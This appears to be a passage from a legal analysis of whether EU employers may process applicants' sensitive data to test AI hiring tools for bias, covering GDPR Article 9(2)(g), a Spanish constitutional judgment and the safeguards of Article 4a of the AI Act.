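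Van Bekkum suggests that national statistics offices could serve as the independent body, since they have long collected sensitive data on a large scale. Using secure multi-party computation, the office and the company could run the test together without the office seeing the company's model or the company seeing the ethnicity data. However, the technique is complex to set up and slows the calculations. Until such a service is widely available, a legislator can reasonably conclude that a law relying on it alone would leave most hiring tools untested.

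According to Ius Laboris' *What kind of data can employers collect*, an employer in Belgium that wants to take positive action (measures that favour a disadvantaged group) must show that the group is at a disadvantage, and the Belgian data protection authority thinks employers can show this without collecting sensitive data. That is plausible for a whole sector, where published labour market figures may be enough. Such figures don't show how one tool scores one employer's applicants, so the authority's necessity objection carries less weight against a bias test.

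Whether a law is necessary also depends on how it is drafted. In *Schecke* (2010), the Court of Justice partly annulled EU rules that required the online publication of farmers' names and the subsidies they received. The legislators had not considered milder options, such as publishing only above a certain amount, and the Court refused to give transparency automatic priority over data protection. Van Bekkum concludes from the case law that a precise and targeted measure has a better chance of being the least restrictive one. A law that allowed employers to collect ethnicity data "to promote fairness" would therefore be vulnerable. Article 4a takes the alternatives in the table into account by allowing the use of sensitive data only when milder methods fail.

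The Commission's proposal for the 2026 regulation would have lowered the standard for using sensitive data from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EDPB and EDPS recommended restoring "strictly", and recital 9 of the adopted text does so. They also asked for examples of systems outside the high-risk category whose bias would justify using sensitive data, and the recital now gives one, tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. Their main concern was that the authorisation for systems outside the high-risk category would be too broad, and they wanted to limit it to cases with sufficiently serious effects. This concern applies less to hiring, because the AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

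### Weighing the gain against the costs

Processing sensitive data can help employers find and correct discrimination that would otherwise go unseen. Van Bekkum adds that equality bodies and researchers could check a system more easily if the organisation held the data, though researchers would benefit only if it shared them. The 2023 article also mentions a symbolic benefit, since people may trust an organisation more if they know that it tests its systems. The article does not find this argument convincing, nor the opposite one, that people trust organisations that do not collect their sensitive data.

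The article gives four more substantial arguments against an exception. The first is that many people dislike an organisation storing their ethnicity or religion, even if nobody ever looks at the record. The Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights both accept that merely storing personal data can interfere with fundamental rights. No safeguard removes this problem completely, although an employer can reduce it by letting applicants skip the question.

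Stored data can also leak or be used for new purposes. A company that knows its customers' sexual orientation might use it for personalised marketing, and the police might demand access to a database once it exists. The article's most extreme example is the Dutch population register, which recorded religion and which the German occupiers used to find Jewish residents. A hiring test involves far fewer people, but some applicants may distrust even a well-meant question about their origin because of such history. Short retention periods and a ban on reuse reduce these risks considerably.

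Companies might also claim to fight discrimination while using the data to build profiles of minorities. The 2023 article cites the researchers Balayn and Gürses, who warn that rules in favour of debiasing could encourage companies to gather more data on the groups most vulnerable to surveillance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the AI Act as first proposed invited inconsistent or deliberately self-serving use of its conditions by letting AI providers interpret them. This seems the most serious drawback, because safeguards work only if the company that wants the data obeys them. Supervision by data protection authorities helps, but they learn about most abuses late, if at all.

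The fourth argument is that methods for removing bias are immature. The article cites interviews with practitioners, who struggled to get accurate data and did not always know which groups to examine. It concluded in 2023 that the justification for an exception was still questionable but would grow stronger as the methods improved.

This argument is stronger against correcting a tool than against testing one. An employer can compare selection rates by simple counting. Repairing the tool without making it worse in other respects may be difficult, but an employer that finds a serious gap can instead stop using it, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius themselves mention.

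The risks of using sensitive data also have to be compared with those of doing nothing. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that using such data to detect bias creates additional risks for the people in the test. But they argued that undetected or uncorrected bias may pose a wider risk to everyone whose data the system later processes and to society.

The earlier example of a tool that selects 30% of majority applicants and 20% of applicants of Moroccan descent shows when this holds, assuming no sound reason explains the gap. Each hiring round attracts 300 majority applicants and 60 of Moroccan descent. A gap of this size could well be due to chance in a single round, so the employer tests three rounds and records the ethnicity of 1,080 people. Over the next two years, it runs 20 more rounds with 1,200 applicants of Moroccan descent. Without the test, the tool would shortlist 240 of them, compared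 with 360 at the majority's rate. The bias would affect slightly more people than the test does, and 120 of them would lose a place on the shortlist, whereas most people in the test file will never notice any harm.

The comparison would have a different result for an employer that uses the tool for only one or two hiring rounds, because it might need to record the ethnicity of nearly everyone the tool ever assesses and have little time left to benefit from the result. The argument also depends on the employer acting on what it finds, since otherwise applicants bear the risk without any benefit.

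The risks and benefits also fall on different people. The applicants in the file have usually been accepted or rejected by the time the employer corrects the tool, so the benefit goes mostly to later applicants. A leak could do the most harm to the minority applicants the test is meant to protect. This does not make a law disproportionate, since people often bear small risks for the benefit of others in the same position, but it is a good reason to protect the file strictly and to use no more people's data than the test requires.

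A law that permits bias tests of hiring tools seems proportionate if it treats sensitive data as a last resort, bans other uses of the data and requires its deletion. Hiring tools determine access to a livelihood, often for thousands of people, and their discrimination is hard to detect without such tests. A law without those limits would probably be disproportionate, because nothing would offset the risk of pretextual collection.

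### What the answers rest on

The EU legislators have decided that bias testing serves a substantial public interest, and the two European data protection bodies agree. An employer does not have to prove this again for a test that falls under Article 4a. Whether the law is proportionate is less certain. The legislators evidently considered Article 4a proportionate, and recital 9 of the EU regulation relies on that provision's conditions and safeguards for compliance with Article 9(2)(g). The 2023 article found the arguments difficult to balance and reached no firm verdict, but it appeared before the AI Act and its safeguards were final.

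The Court of Justice has not ruled on whether testing an AI system for discrimination satisfies Article 9(2)(g), and no national court seems to have published a judgment on it either. *Digital Rights Ireland* and *Schecke* show how the Court would approach the question, but both concerned data on very large numbers of people who gained little from the measure.

The consequences of a challenge would depend on whether national or EU law authorised the processing. A national court could disregard a disproportionate national law on bias testing, but it cannot declare an EU regulation invalid, so a judge who doubted the validity of Article 4a would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice. Until that court ruled, an employer that had met the conditions of Article 4a would be much safer than one relying on a doubtful national law.

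Guidance may come sooner than a judgment. The European Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in June 2026 that the guidelines would cover bias detection with concrete examples and that a final version could follow by the end of the year. Guidelines do not bind courts, but they would show employers how their supervisory authorities intend to apply the test.

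## Why the exception needs a law that authorises the processing

An employer that wants to know whether its hiring tool disadvantages ethnic minorities is pursuing a substantial public interest, but that alone does not allow it to record applicants' ethnicity. Article 9(2)(g) covers only processing "on the basis of Union or Member State law", so a legislator must first have permitted this use of the data.

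### Who does the weighing

Under Article 6(1)(f), the legitimate interests basis, the controller makes the assessment itself. It names an interest, checks that it needs the data to pursue it, and weighs that interest against those of the people concerned. Suppose an employer wants to know whether its hiring tool favours applicants who live near the office. It already has their addresses, the analysis takes little work, and it can go ahead once it has written down its reasoning. The EDPB has published criteria for this assessment, as LetsLaw's *IA* reports, and an authority or court can later find that the employer weighed the interests badly. But the employer decides first, and no legislator has to approve its purpose. This freedom makes the basis popular. Clifford Chance's *Data Protection and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) summarises guidance in which the Spanish data protection agency,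 the AEPD, listed legitimate interests among the most common bases for processing with AI.

For ethnicity, religion or health data, the legislator first decides whether the purpose is important enough, who may use which data, and with what protection. The employer then decides whether the law permits its own test and whether the test really needs the data.

If companies could decide for themselves what counts as a substantial public interest, the ban on processing sensitive data would have little effect, because most companies can describe their purposes as useful to society. An insurer could collect health records to keep premiums affordable, and a landlord could record tenants' religion to promote mixed neighbourhoods.

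### Reasons for the rule

Citizens disagree about whether companies should be allowed to keep records of people's ethnicity. Legislators have to debate the question in public and answer to voters for the result, whereas an employer answers to its owners. This reason for requiring a law carries more weight in some countries than in others, because recital 41 of the GDPR does not require an act of parliament. A government decree can be enough if the national constitution allows it. Spain's data protection act is stricter and requires a rule with the rank of a statute for any processing that relies on Article 9(2)(g) and Spanish law.

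Recital 41 requires the law to be clear and precise, so that people can foresee how it will apply to them. An applicant who sends a CV to twenty employers could read one law and learn that employers may ask about ethnic origin to test their software, that recruiters may not see the answer, and when the employer must delete it. If each employer relied on its own view of the public interest, the applicant would have to read twenty explanations, and would probably receive them only after applying.

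The rule also restrains powerful private parties, even when their aims are respectable. Hunton's *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR* describes how the supermarket chain Mercadona ran facial recognition in 48 shops for several months to find people with criminal convictions or restraining orders, for instance for assaulting shop staff. The system captured the face of everyone who came in, including children and employees. In July 2021 the AEPD fined Mercadona €2.52 million for using it unlawfully. A company in that position faces the danger to its staff every day but hardly feels the intrusion on its customers, so it is badly placed to weigh one against the other.

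Requiring a law can delay useful testing because legislators are slow. From May 2018 until July 2026, an employer in a member state without a suitable law of its own could not use the exception to test a bought-in hiring tool for bias, although few people disputed the aim. Some biased tools probably went unexamined as a result.

### A Spanish law that failed

The authorising law must do more than mention the public interest. In December 2018 the Spanish parliament added an article to the country's electoral law. Under its first paragraph, the public interest covered political parties' collection of data on people's political opinions, in the context of their electoral activities, only if the parties offered "adequate safeguards". Political opinions are special category data, so the parties needed a law authorising the collection, and this paragraph was meant to provide that authorisation.

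Spain's Ombudsman challenged the paragraph in March 2019, and the constitutional court annulled it eleven weeks later. In the Tribunal Constitucional's *STC 76/2019, de 22 de mayo de 2019* (2019), the judges found three defects, each of which violated the right to data protection on its own.

The legislators had not said which public interest the processing served. The government's lawyer suggested that the aim was to make democracy work better, but the judges found this almost as vague as "public interest". Everything parties do is supposed to serve democracy, so that aim did not explain why they needed this particular information. The Ombudsman did not have to show that the parties would misuse the data. If a court cannot tell what the processing is for, it cannot judge whether the purpose is legitimate or the means proportionate.

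The legislators had also set only one limit, the reference to electoral activities. It did little to restrict parties, because they carry on such activities outside election campaigns too, and Spain holds elections often. The Ombudsman had pointed out that the law didn't specify, among other things, where parties could gather the data or whether they could pass them on to others.

The dispute was mostly about the missing safeguards. The government's lawyer argued that political parties could find them in the GDPR and the Spanish data protection act, and that the AEPD had spelled them out in a circular. The agency issued that circular two days after the Ombudsman filed the case, and explained in its preamble that it was identifying the safeguards because the legislators had not.

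The judges rejected this, holding that legislators must put the safeguards in the law that permits the processing, or refer expressly and precisely to another rule of sufficient rank. The GDPR and the Spanish act together have almost two hundred articles, and none specifically covers safeguards for political opinions, so the parties would have had to work out which safeguards applied. The agency could not fix the law either, because it can issue circulars only to apply existing rules. The judges also read the GDPR as leaving this task to legislators. Its general protections are designed for ordinary data, and whoever permits the use of special category data has to add specific ones.

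The judgment applies the Spanish constitution, and the court said it was not reviewing whether the electoral law complied with the GDPR, so the judgment binds nobody outside Spain. But the three defects correspond closely to what Article 9(2)(g) requires, and the judges relied on *Digital Rights Ireland*, in which the Court of Justice required clear and precise rules on the scope of a measure and minimum safeguards against abuse. A court in another member state could reach the same result from EU law alone.

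### What a law on bias testing must contain

A legislator could easily repeat the Spanish mistake in a law on fairness in hiring, for example by allowing employers to process data on ethnic origin "in the interest of fair recruitment, provided that they offer adequate safeguards". The table compares that wording with rules that would have a much better chance of being upheld.

| What the law must settle | Wording that would probably fail | Rules that would have a better chance |
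|---|---|---|
| Interest and purpose | "In the interest of fair recruitment" | Employers may measure whether a selection procedure disadvantages applicants because of ethnic origin, religion, disability or sexual orientation |
| Limits | "In the context of recruitment" | The law names who may run the test, which data they may use and whose, and bans using the answers in decisions about individual applicants |
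| Safeguards | "Provided that they offer adequate safeguards" | The law keeps recruiters away from the data, requires the employer to store them separately from applications, and sets a point at which it must delete them |

According to the Tribunal Constitucional, how strict the safeguards must be depends mainly on the type of processing, the nature of the data, and the likelihood and gravity of abuse. It considered collecting data for statistics less problematic than collecting them for a specific purpose. This distinction favours bias tests because they compare groups, whereas a political party that knows a voter's opinions can target that voter. But the test file still links each applicant to an ethnic group, and anyone who obtained it could use it against the applicants. The court added that legislators must update the safeguards if less intrusive techniques become available.

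The drafting of the AI Act shows a milder version of the same problem. The European Commission's 2021 proposal let providers of high-risk systems use special category data for bias correction, subject to "appropriate safeguards". It was better than the Spanish rule because it gave examples of safeguards, such as technical limits on reuse. But, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out, it seemed to let developers decide what was appropriate. The European Parliament then added specific obligations. In *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, written shortly before the Act's adoption, the same two researchers called the new text a considerable improvement.

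Employers should check that the authorising law contains these three elements before relying on it. Official guidance can help to interpret a law that has them, but if the Spanish judges' reasoning is right, it cannot supply missing elements, however detailed it is and whichever authority issues it.

### The Spanish agency's position on private companies

According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the AEPD states in its guidance on AI that a private entity cannot claim the public interest for processing personal data unless a law provides for it. The firm discusses this mainly in connection with the public interest basis in Article 6(1)(e), but the text of Article 9(2)(g) contains the same condition. The guidance dates from 2020, and the AEPD's *Tratamientos que incluyen Inteligencia Artificial (IA)* (2025) still lists it. Under this position, companies can use the exception only if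 a law permits it, however good their purpose.

The AEPD (2021) took a strict view of a company's plan to use facial recognition on new customers, in its offices and online. The company wanted to verify their identity, carry out the checks required by Spain's anti-money-laundering act, and control fraud. According to *Informe de la AEPD sobre el tratamiento de datos* (2021), a note on the opinion by the law firm ECIJA, the agency refused to accept a public interest in systems that search for one face among many unless a statute expressly recognises that interest. ECIJA thought that comparing a face with a single stored picture could still be lawful.

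The company had a statutory duty to know who its customers were, and that duty served a serious public interest, but the agency still wanted a law that covered the use of biometric data. The opinion concerns biometrics and is only one national authority's view, but the company's position closely resembles that of an employer that relies on its duty not to discriminate to justify processing sensitive data.

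### Whether the ban on discrimination is authorisation enough

Every member state prohibits discrimination in recruitment, so if equality law could authorise the processing, employers would have had an authorising law all along. Whether equality law can do this remains important now that Article 4a exists, because that article deals with bias in AI. An employer that wants to check the decisions of recruiters who read every CV themselves needs a different law.

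Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found no detailed argument in the literature for the view that data protection law does not prevent employers from using sensitive data to check for discrimination, but a reasonable one can be made. Employers are liable even for indirect discrimination they never noticed, so a legislator that imposes this duty must arguably also have intended to allow the checks needed to fulfil it.

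The history of the ban supports this argument, because legislators protect sensitive data partly to prevent discrimination. A Council of Europe resolution of 1973 recommended that organisations not record information that might lead to unfair discrimination, and under recital 71 of the GDPR, controllers that profile people should prevent discriminatory effects. It would be odd if a ban with that purpose stopped employers from finding out whether they discriminate.

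The argument against relying on equality law is that it forbids discriminatory outcomes but does not permit any processing. Its aim of preventing ethnic discrimination at work is specific enough to meet the Spanish judgment's standard for purpose, but it lacks the limits and safeguards for collecting ethnicity data that the judgment also requires. An applicant who read it would learn that an employer may not reject them for being Muslim, but could not foresee that the employer might ask whether they are. The employer could reply that the GDPR's general rules on security and deletion fill the gap, but the Spanish government's lawyer made that argument unsuccessfully.

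If a legal duty implied a power to process sensitive data, that power would also be hard to limit, because more data make almost any duty easier to fulfil. Employers must keep their workplaces safe, for example, and complete medical records of all staff would help them do so. Legislators have generally granted such powers explicitly. Dutch employers have a duty to help sick employees return to work, but a separate legal provision lets them process health data for this, and it specifies which organisations may do so and for which purposes. Even with that permission, the Dutch data protection authority requires employers to keep checking whether they still need the data. Although the provision rests on the employment exception in Article 9(2)(b), it shows how a law can grant permission to process data separately from the duty.

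In September 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that the Dutch dating app Breeze could and should adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination. Writing in early 2024, Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum considered that Breeze had no suitable exception for using data on its users' ethnicity to do so. Breeze could ask for consent, but they expected so many users to refuse that the sample would be useless. If a finding addressed to one company about its own algorithm did not authorise the processing, a general ban on discrimination can hardly do so.

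An employer can often obey equality law without ethnicity data, for instance by removing criteria it cannot justify or by giving up the tool. But an employer that gives up the tool and returns to human recruiters may replace a bias it could have measured with one it can't.

The actions of legislators are better evidence that existing equality law does not authorise the processing. In 2020 the Dutch government told parliament it intended to let developers of algorithms use special category data against discrimination in certain cases, as an exception to the ban in Article 9. The Netherlands already had a general equal treatment act, which the government evidently did not think was sufficient. The EU had its equality directives for two decades before it wrote an exception for bias testing into the AI Act. Legislators sometimes pass laws only to remove doubt, but both the Dutch plan and the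 EU exception treat the processing as forbidden unless a new rule permits it.

A duty to investigate comes closer to authorising the processing than a ban on discrimination does, because it at least requires a check. Van Bekkum mentions Finland, where all employers must assess how far they achieve equality in their functions, though he does not know whether the legislators had AI systems in mind. But an employer could make that assessment by reviewing its procedures, so the duty alone does not show that the legislators accepted employers recording anyone's ethnicity.

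Equality law alone therefore does not satisfy Article 9(2)(g). It shows why the interest is substantial, and it strengthens the employer's case in the balancing of interests under Article 6(1)(f). But the text of the exception does not support treating equality law as the law that authorises the processing, and no court seems to have accepted that position.

### What has changed since 2023

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023) used the same reasoning in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* to conclude that bias testing needed a new exception. They found that the GDPR banned the collection of sensitive data in many situations, and they knew of no law in the EU or any member state that allowed it for auditing AI systems. They considered a new law legally necessary for such tests but did not recommend one.

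Legislation has since followed, at first only for providers of high-risk systems. Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum noted that this did not seem to cover an organisation that rents a finished system, as most employers with a bought-in hiring tool do. Article 4a now covers these organisations too, and some member states may have suitable laws of their own. An employer whose test falls outside all of these laws still has no law that authorises the processing, as was the case for employers in 2023. It can seek valid consent or use other data, but it cannot rely on the substantial public interest exception.

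## The authorisation in EU law: Article 4a of the AI Act

Article 4a of the AI Act is now an authorising law for most employers that use a bought-in hiring tool. It allows companies to use special category data to detect and correct bias in AI systems if they meet six conditions. Because it is part of an EU regulation, it applies in every member state without a national law to implement it.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

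The original AI Act of June 2024 contained a narrower rule in Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 10(2) requires these providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases, and to take suitable measures against any they find. Article 10(5) let them use special category data where strictly necessary for this work.

Article 10(5) did not help an employer that only used a tool. Van Bekkum noted that it also did not let providers pass sensitive data on to deployers, such as these employers. He saw this as a weakness, since whether a tool discriminates often depends on how the deployer uses it.

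Article 10(5), which covered only providers, never applied. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, deleted it and inserted Article 4a among the general provisions at the beginning of the Act. The Commission had proposed the replacement in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council approved it in June 2026. Most of what lawyers wrote about Article 10(5) is still useful because the legislators kept its six conditions almost word for word, but any statement that only providers may use sensitive data is out of date.

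### Different paragraphs for vendors and employers

Paragraph 1 of Article 4a preserves the old rule for providers of high-risk systems, and paragraph 2 extends the authorisation to everyone else.

| | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Deployers of high-risk AI systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models |
| In the example | The vendor of the CV-rating tool | The employer that uses it |
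| Purpose | The work against bias that Article 10(2) requires | Detecting and correcting possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination banned by EU law |
| Duty to test | Yes, under Article 10(2), from 2 December 2027 | None |
| Conditions | Strict necessity and the six conditions | The same |

The AI Act classifies hiring tools as high-risk. Annex III lists systems intended for recruitment or selection, including those that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates (quoted in Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but van Bekkum points out that the exemptions do not cover systems that profile people, such as tools that score applicants.

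An employer that builds its own tool is a provider and falls under paragraph 1. Under Article 25, an employer can also become a provider without meaning to, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts another system to a high-risk use, for example by having a general-purpose chatbot rank CVs. It would then take on the provider's duties, including examining data for bias.

Paragraph 2 creates no obligation to look for bias, as its last sentence confirms. An employer that never tests its tool does not breach Article 4a, though it remains liable under equality law if the tool discriminates. An employer that wants to test needs no evidence of bias beforehand, because the paragraph covers "possible biases". The bias must be likely to cause harm if it exists, which is easy to show for a tool that decides whose application a recruiter reads. The paragraph also singles out systems whose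 outputs influence their later inputs. A CV-rating tool is one such system if the vendor retrains it on the people the employer hired from its shortlists, and a small bias can then grow with each round of retraining.

The two paragraphs may also differ in what the tester can examine. Van Bekkum reads Article 10(5) as covering only biases in the data sets used to develop a system. On that reading, a provider could not collect ethnicity data to look for bias in the finished model, or for bias that appears only when a customer uses it in a new setting. Paragraph 1 still refers to Article 10(2), so the same limit may apply to vendors. But the Act's definitions, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, describe testing data as data for independently evaluating the system, and a vendor can hardly check an evaluation for bias without looking at the scores. Paragraph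 2 does not mention data sets, so the employer can compare the tool's actual decisions across groups.

Article 4a does not cover every kind of selection. Van Bekkum explains that the legislators wanted to exclude simple traditional software from the definition of an AI system, and that what distinguishes an AI system is its ability to infer outputs from inputs. A fixed filter that rejects everyone without a driving licence probably lacks that ability. Such a filter may disadvantage disabled applicants, but the employer could not rely on Article 4a to measure the effect.

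### Why Article 4a applies before the duties

The main duties for hiring tools do not apply until 2 December 2027. The legislators postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the necessary authorities. If the authorisation had stayed in Article 10, it would have been postponed too.

The legislators explain in recital 9 that they avoided this so that providers could look for bias lawfully while preparing for the duties. A vendor that wants its CV-rating tool to comply from the first day has to examine its data well before then. This reason concerns only vendors, but the article sets no later date for paragraph 2, so employers can also test their tools now.

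Recital 9 and the articles differ slightly on the start date. The recital refers to the date on which the AI Act itself applies, which for most of the Act was 2 August 2026. But Article 4a is in Chapter I, which has applied since February 2025, so it took effect when it entered into force on 27 July. The difference could matter only for tests conducted in those six days.

Article 111(2) raises a more serious difficulty. For high-risk systems already on the market before the duties start, the Act applies to operators only if the design later changes significantly. "Operators" includes deployers, and the only express exception is Article 5, on prohibited practices. Read literally, this might prevent an employer from relying on Article 4a for a tool that a vendor first sold in 2025 and has not significantly redesigned.

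A court is unlikely to accept that literal reading. Every hiring tool now in use went on the market before December 2027, so the reading could deny the authorisation to the same employers to whom the legislators had just extended it. In recital 39, the European Union describes the rule as a grace period that spares older systems additional obligations and certification. Article 4a is a permission, so employers lose nothing if it applies to those systems.

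The grace period affects who tests, because it has no end date for tools that private employers use, as long as the design stays the same. The vendor of such a tool may therefore never have a duty under the AI Act to examine its data for bias, and the employer's own test may be the only one. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

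### The six conditions

An employer must meet all six conditions in paragraph 1, because paragraph 2 incorporates them. If it fails to meet any one of them, it has no authorisation, and its processing breaches Article 9 of the GDPR as well as the AI Act.

| Condition | What the law requires | What it means for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Last resort | Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | It must be able to explain why invented applications or postcode figures would not reveal the gap |
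| (b) Technical protection | Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | It replaces names with candidate numbers and stores the ethnicity data where the recruitment software cannot read them |
| (c) Controlled access | Strict, documented access for authorised people who are bound to confidentiality | It authorises perhaps two analysts, and a log records each time they open the file |
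| (d) No other parties | Other parties do not receive the data or gain access to them | It does not give the file to the vendor for the vendor's own purposes |
| (e) Deletion | The data are deleted when the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It sets an end date before the test and deletes the file earlier if the correction succeeds |
| (f) Written reasons | The GDPR record of processing explains why sensitive data were strictly necessary and other data were not enough | It writes down its reasons before it asks applicants anything |

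Condition (a) requires the employer to show only that other data cannot detect and correct bias "effectively", not that they are useless. A test with invented applications can therefore be useful but insufficient. Van Bekkum thinks the exception could also cover the sensitive data a provider needs to produce realistic synthetic data.

The word "technical" in condition (b) means that telling staff not to re-use the file is not enough. The standard also rises over time, because measures that are state of the art in 2026 may be outdated a few years later.

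If the test finds no bias, there is nothing to correct, so the only limit under condition (e) is the retention period. But the GDPR's storage limitation principle still requires the employer to delete the data once it no longer needs them, which will usually be soon after the analysis. If the test finds a gap and the vendor adjusts the tool, the employer can reasonably run the same 1,080 applications through the new version before it treats the bias as corrected. After that, it cannot keep the file to check the tool again a year later and would have to collect new data. It can keep the selection rates, which no longer identify anyone.

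An employer that expects lawsuits may want to keep the data because it could be its best evidence, but Article 4a's deletion requirement has no exception for this purpose. If an applicant has brought a claim, the employer may be able to keep the relevant data under the legal claims exception in Article 9(2)(f) of the GDPR, but no longer under Article 4a.

Under paragraph 1, the processing may take place only if all six conditions are met. An employer must therefore write down the reasons required by condition (f) before it starts the test, rather than waiting for an authority to ask for them.

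### Whether the vendor may see the data

The AI Act does not define the "other parties" in condition (d). Who counts as one determines whether an employer can have the vendor or an outside auditor run its test, or even store the file on a cloud company's servers.

There is a case for a strict reading that excludes everyone outside the employer's organisation. The legislators could have used the GDPR's defined term "third party", which does not include processors, in Article 4a, but they chose a different expression. Courts also read exceptions to the ban on processing special category data narrowly, and a file that never leaves the employer is less likely to leak.

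The arguments for letting processors see the data seem stronger. Article 4a applies in addition to the GDPR, which allows a controller to use a processor and regulates their relationship. The processor may act only on the controller's instructions, and the people who handle the data must be bound to confidentiality. That fits condition (c), which requires authorised people with confidentiality obligations but does not require them to be the employer's own staff. The strict reading would also defeat much of the purpose of paragraph 2. Many employers keep their personnel data on someone else's servers and employ nobody who can carry out a bias test, so they could hardly use the authorisation.

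No court seems to have decided the point. An employer that uses a processor should at least have a contract that limits the processor to the test and forbids it from keeping a copy.

Even if processors may see the data, the vendor is not always a processor. A vendor that wants to use the employer's ethnicity data to improve the product it sells to other customers pursues its own purpose and is a controller. It is therefore another party on either reading, and the employer is not allowed to give it the data. The same applies to a parent company that wants to compare hiring across its subsidiaries. If the employer and vendor design a test together and both decide its purpose, they may be joint controllers. They could argue that neither is an outsider to the test, but relying on this would be risky because they remain separate organisations.

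The vendor faces the same restriction, so it cannot give the employer ethnicity data it has collected from volunteers under paragraph 1. Van Bekkum thinks a provider may still receive sensitive data, at least in anonymised form, from a body that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office. On this view, condition (d) restricts the tester's use of the data but not their source. Whether the office may release the data would depend on the law under which it holds them.

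The employer and the vendor can freely exchange results that identify nobody. For example, the employer may tell the vendor that the tool selects 30% of majority applicants and 20% of applicants of Moroccan descent, because these rates describe large groups. But a rate for a group of two people could reveal what happened to each of them.

They can also avoid most of the dispute if the vendor gives the employer each applicant's score with a candidate number, and the employer adds the ethnicity data in its own system and calculates the rates. The vendor then never sees any sensitive data. A cloud host might still hold the file, but it cannot read it if the employer encrypts the file and keeps the key.

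### The Article 6 basis

Article 4a adds to the GDPR's requirements without replacing them, although the legislators call it a "legal basis" in recital 9. The EDPB and EDPS wrote in their joint opinion that all the GDPR's conditions apply in full to anyone who relies on the article, and they distinguished the legal basis that Article 6 of the GDPR requires from the exception that Article 9 requires. Article 4a therefore lifts the ban on processing special category data, but the employer still needs a legal basis under Article 6(1).

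For providers, van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis, because Article 10(2) requires them to examine their data for bias. But that duty does not apply until December 2027, so a vendor that tests its tool earlier will probably have to rely on legitimate interests. A vendor whose older tool falls under the grace period may never be able to cite the duty. An employer cannot derive a legal obligation from Article 4a either, since paragraph 2 expressly creates none.

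The EDPB makes a similar distinction under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) states that platforms' duties to protect minors can provide a legal obligation if the processing is necessary and proportionate. Under the guidelines, platforms can rely on legitimate interests when they investigate illegal content voluntarily, as the EDPB (2026) notes in its report on the public consultation. A private employer's bias test is also voluntary, so legitimate interests fits there too.

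The EDPB's final *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted on 10 November, explain how an employer that relies on legitimate interests should assess them. Before it starts processing, the employer should document its interest, its need for the data and how that interest weighs against applicants' interests. The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and present rather than hypothetical.

An employer that already uses the tool, or is about to, can meet the requirement of a present interest. Its explanation of why the processing is necessary will be almost the same as the reasons it records under condition (f), so it can prepare the two documents together. The balancing depends partly on what applicants expect. Few people expect a question about their religion when they apply for a customer service job, so the employer should explain the test where it asks the question.

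When testing relies on legitimate interests, applicants may object to the use of their data. Van Bekkum warns that if too many do, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

### Whether the employer may ask applicants for new data

Article 4a appears to cover collecting new sensitive data as well as using data a company already holds. It refers to "processing" and never mentions collection, but in the GDPR collection is a form of processing. Van Bekkum describes Article 10(5), which uses the same wording, as allowing providers to collect sensitive data. If Article 4a covered only data already held, paragraph 2 would also be nearly useless for hiring, because employers rarely hold data on the ethnicity of rejected applicants.

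Article 4a authorises the employer to ask applicants for sensitive data but does not oblige them to answer. The strict necessity requirement also limits how many people the employer may ask. Van Bekkum suggests that a provider could often use a sample instead of the full data set and recommends calculating the smallest sample that would serve the purpose. An employer that could detect a gap between ethnic groups with data from three hiring rounds should not collect ethnicity data in all 20 rounds it plans for the next two years.

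National law may add limits. Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows member states to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better, and the GDPR lets them add conditions for health data and for data processed in the employment context. Even though Article 4a applies directly, an employer that wants to ask about disability should check national rules on what it may ask applicants.

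### Whether the safeguards satisfy the GDPR

Recital 9 states that Article 4a complies with Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, but a recital cannot settle whether it does. Article 4a does avoid the main defects for which the Spanish constitutional court annulled the rule on political parties, because it states a purpose, identifies who may pursue it and puts specific safeguards in the law itself. In their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS criticised other parts of the proposal but did not ask for more safeguards.

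Article 4a is still imprecise in places. The Act does not define bias, and van Bekkum observes that the word could cover a calculation error as well as prejudice against a group. The controller sets its own retention period. No condition expressly forbids an employer from using an applicant's answer when deciding on that applicant, although the stated purpose and the limits on re-use clearly imply such a ban. The GDPR's general principles help to fill these gaps, but the Spanish judges did not accept general principles as a substitute for specific safeguards.

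A court would probably still uphold Article 4a, because the Spanish law lacked nearly all the safeguards, while Article 4a lacks only some details. Its provisions on access, sharing and deletion address the most important risks in a bias test.

The six conditions are not a complete list, because paragraph 1 also requires "appropriate safeguards" in general. Van Bekkum thinks providers may need to go beyond the listed measures to minimise the intrusion, for instance by involving a trusted third party that already stores the data. Condition (d) makes such an arrangement legally uncertain, and the Act does not specify how to reconcile the two.

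### What the data protection authorities asked for

In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS supported the extension to deployers in principle but wanted changes to the Commission's draft. The legislators accepted most of those changes.

| Request in Joint Opinion 1/2026 | Final text |
|---|---|
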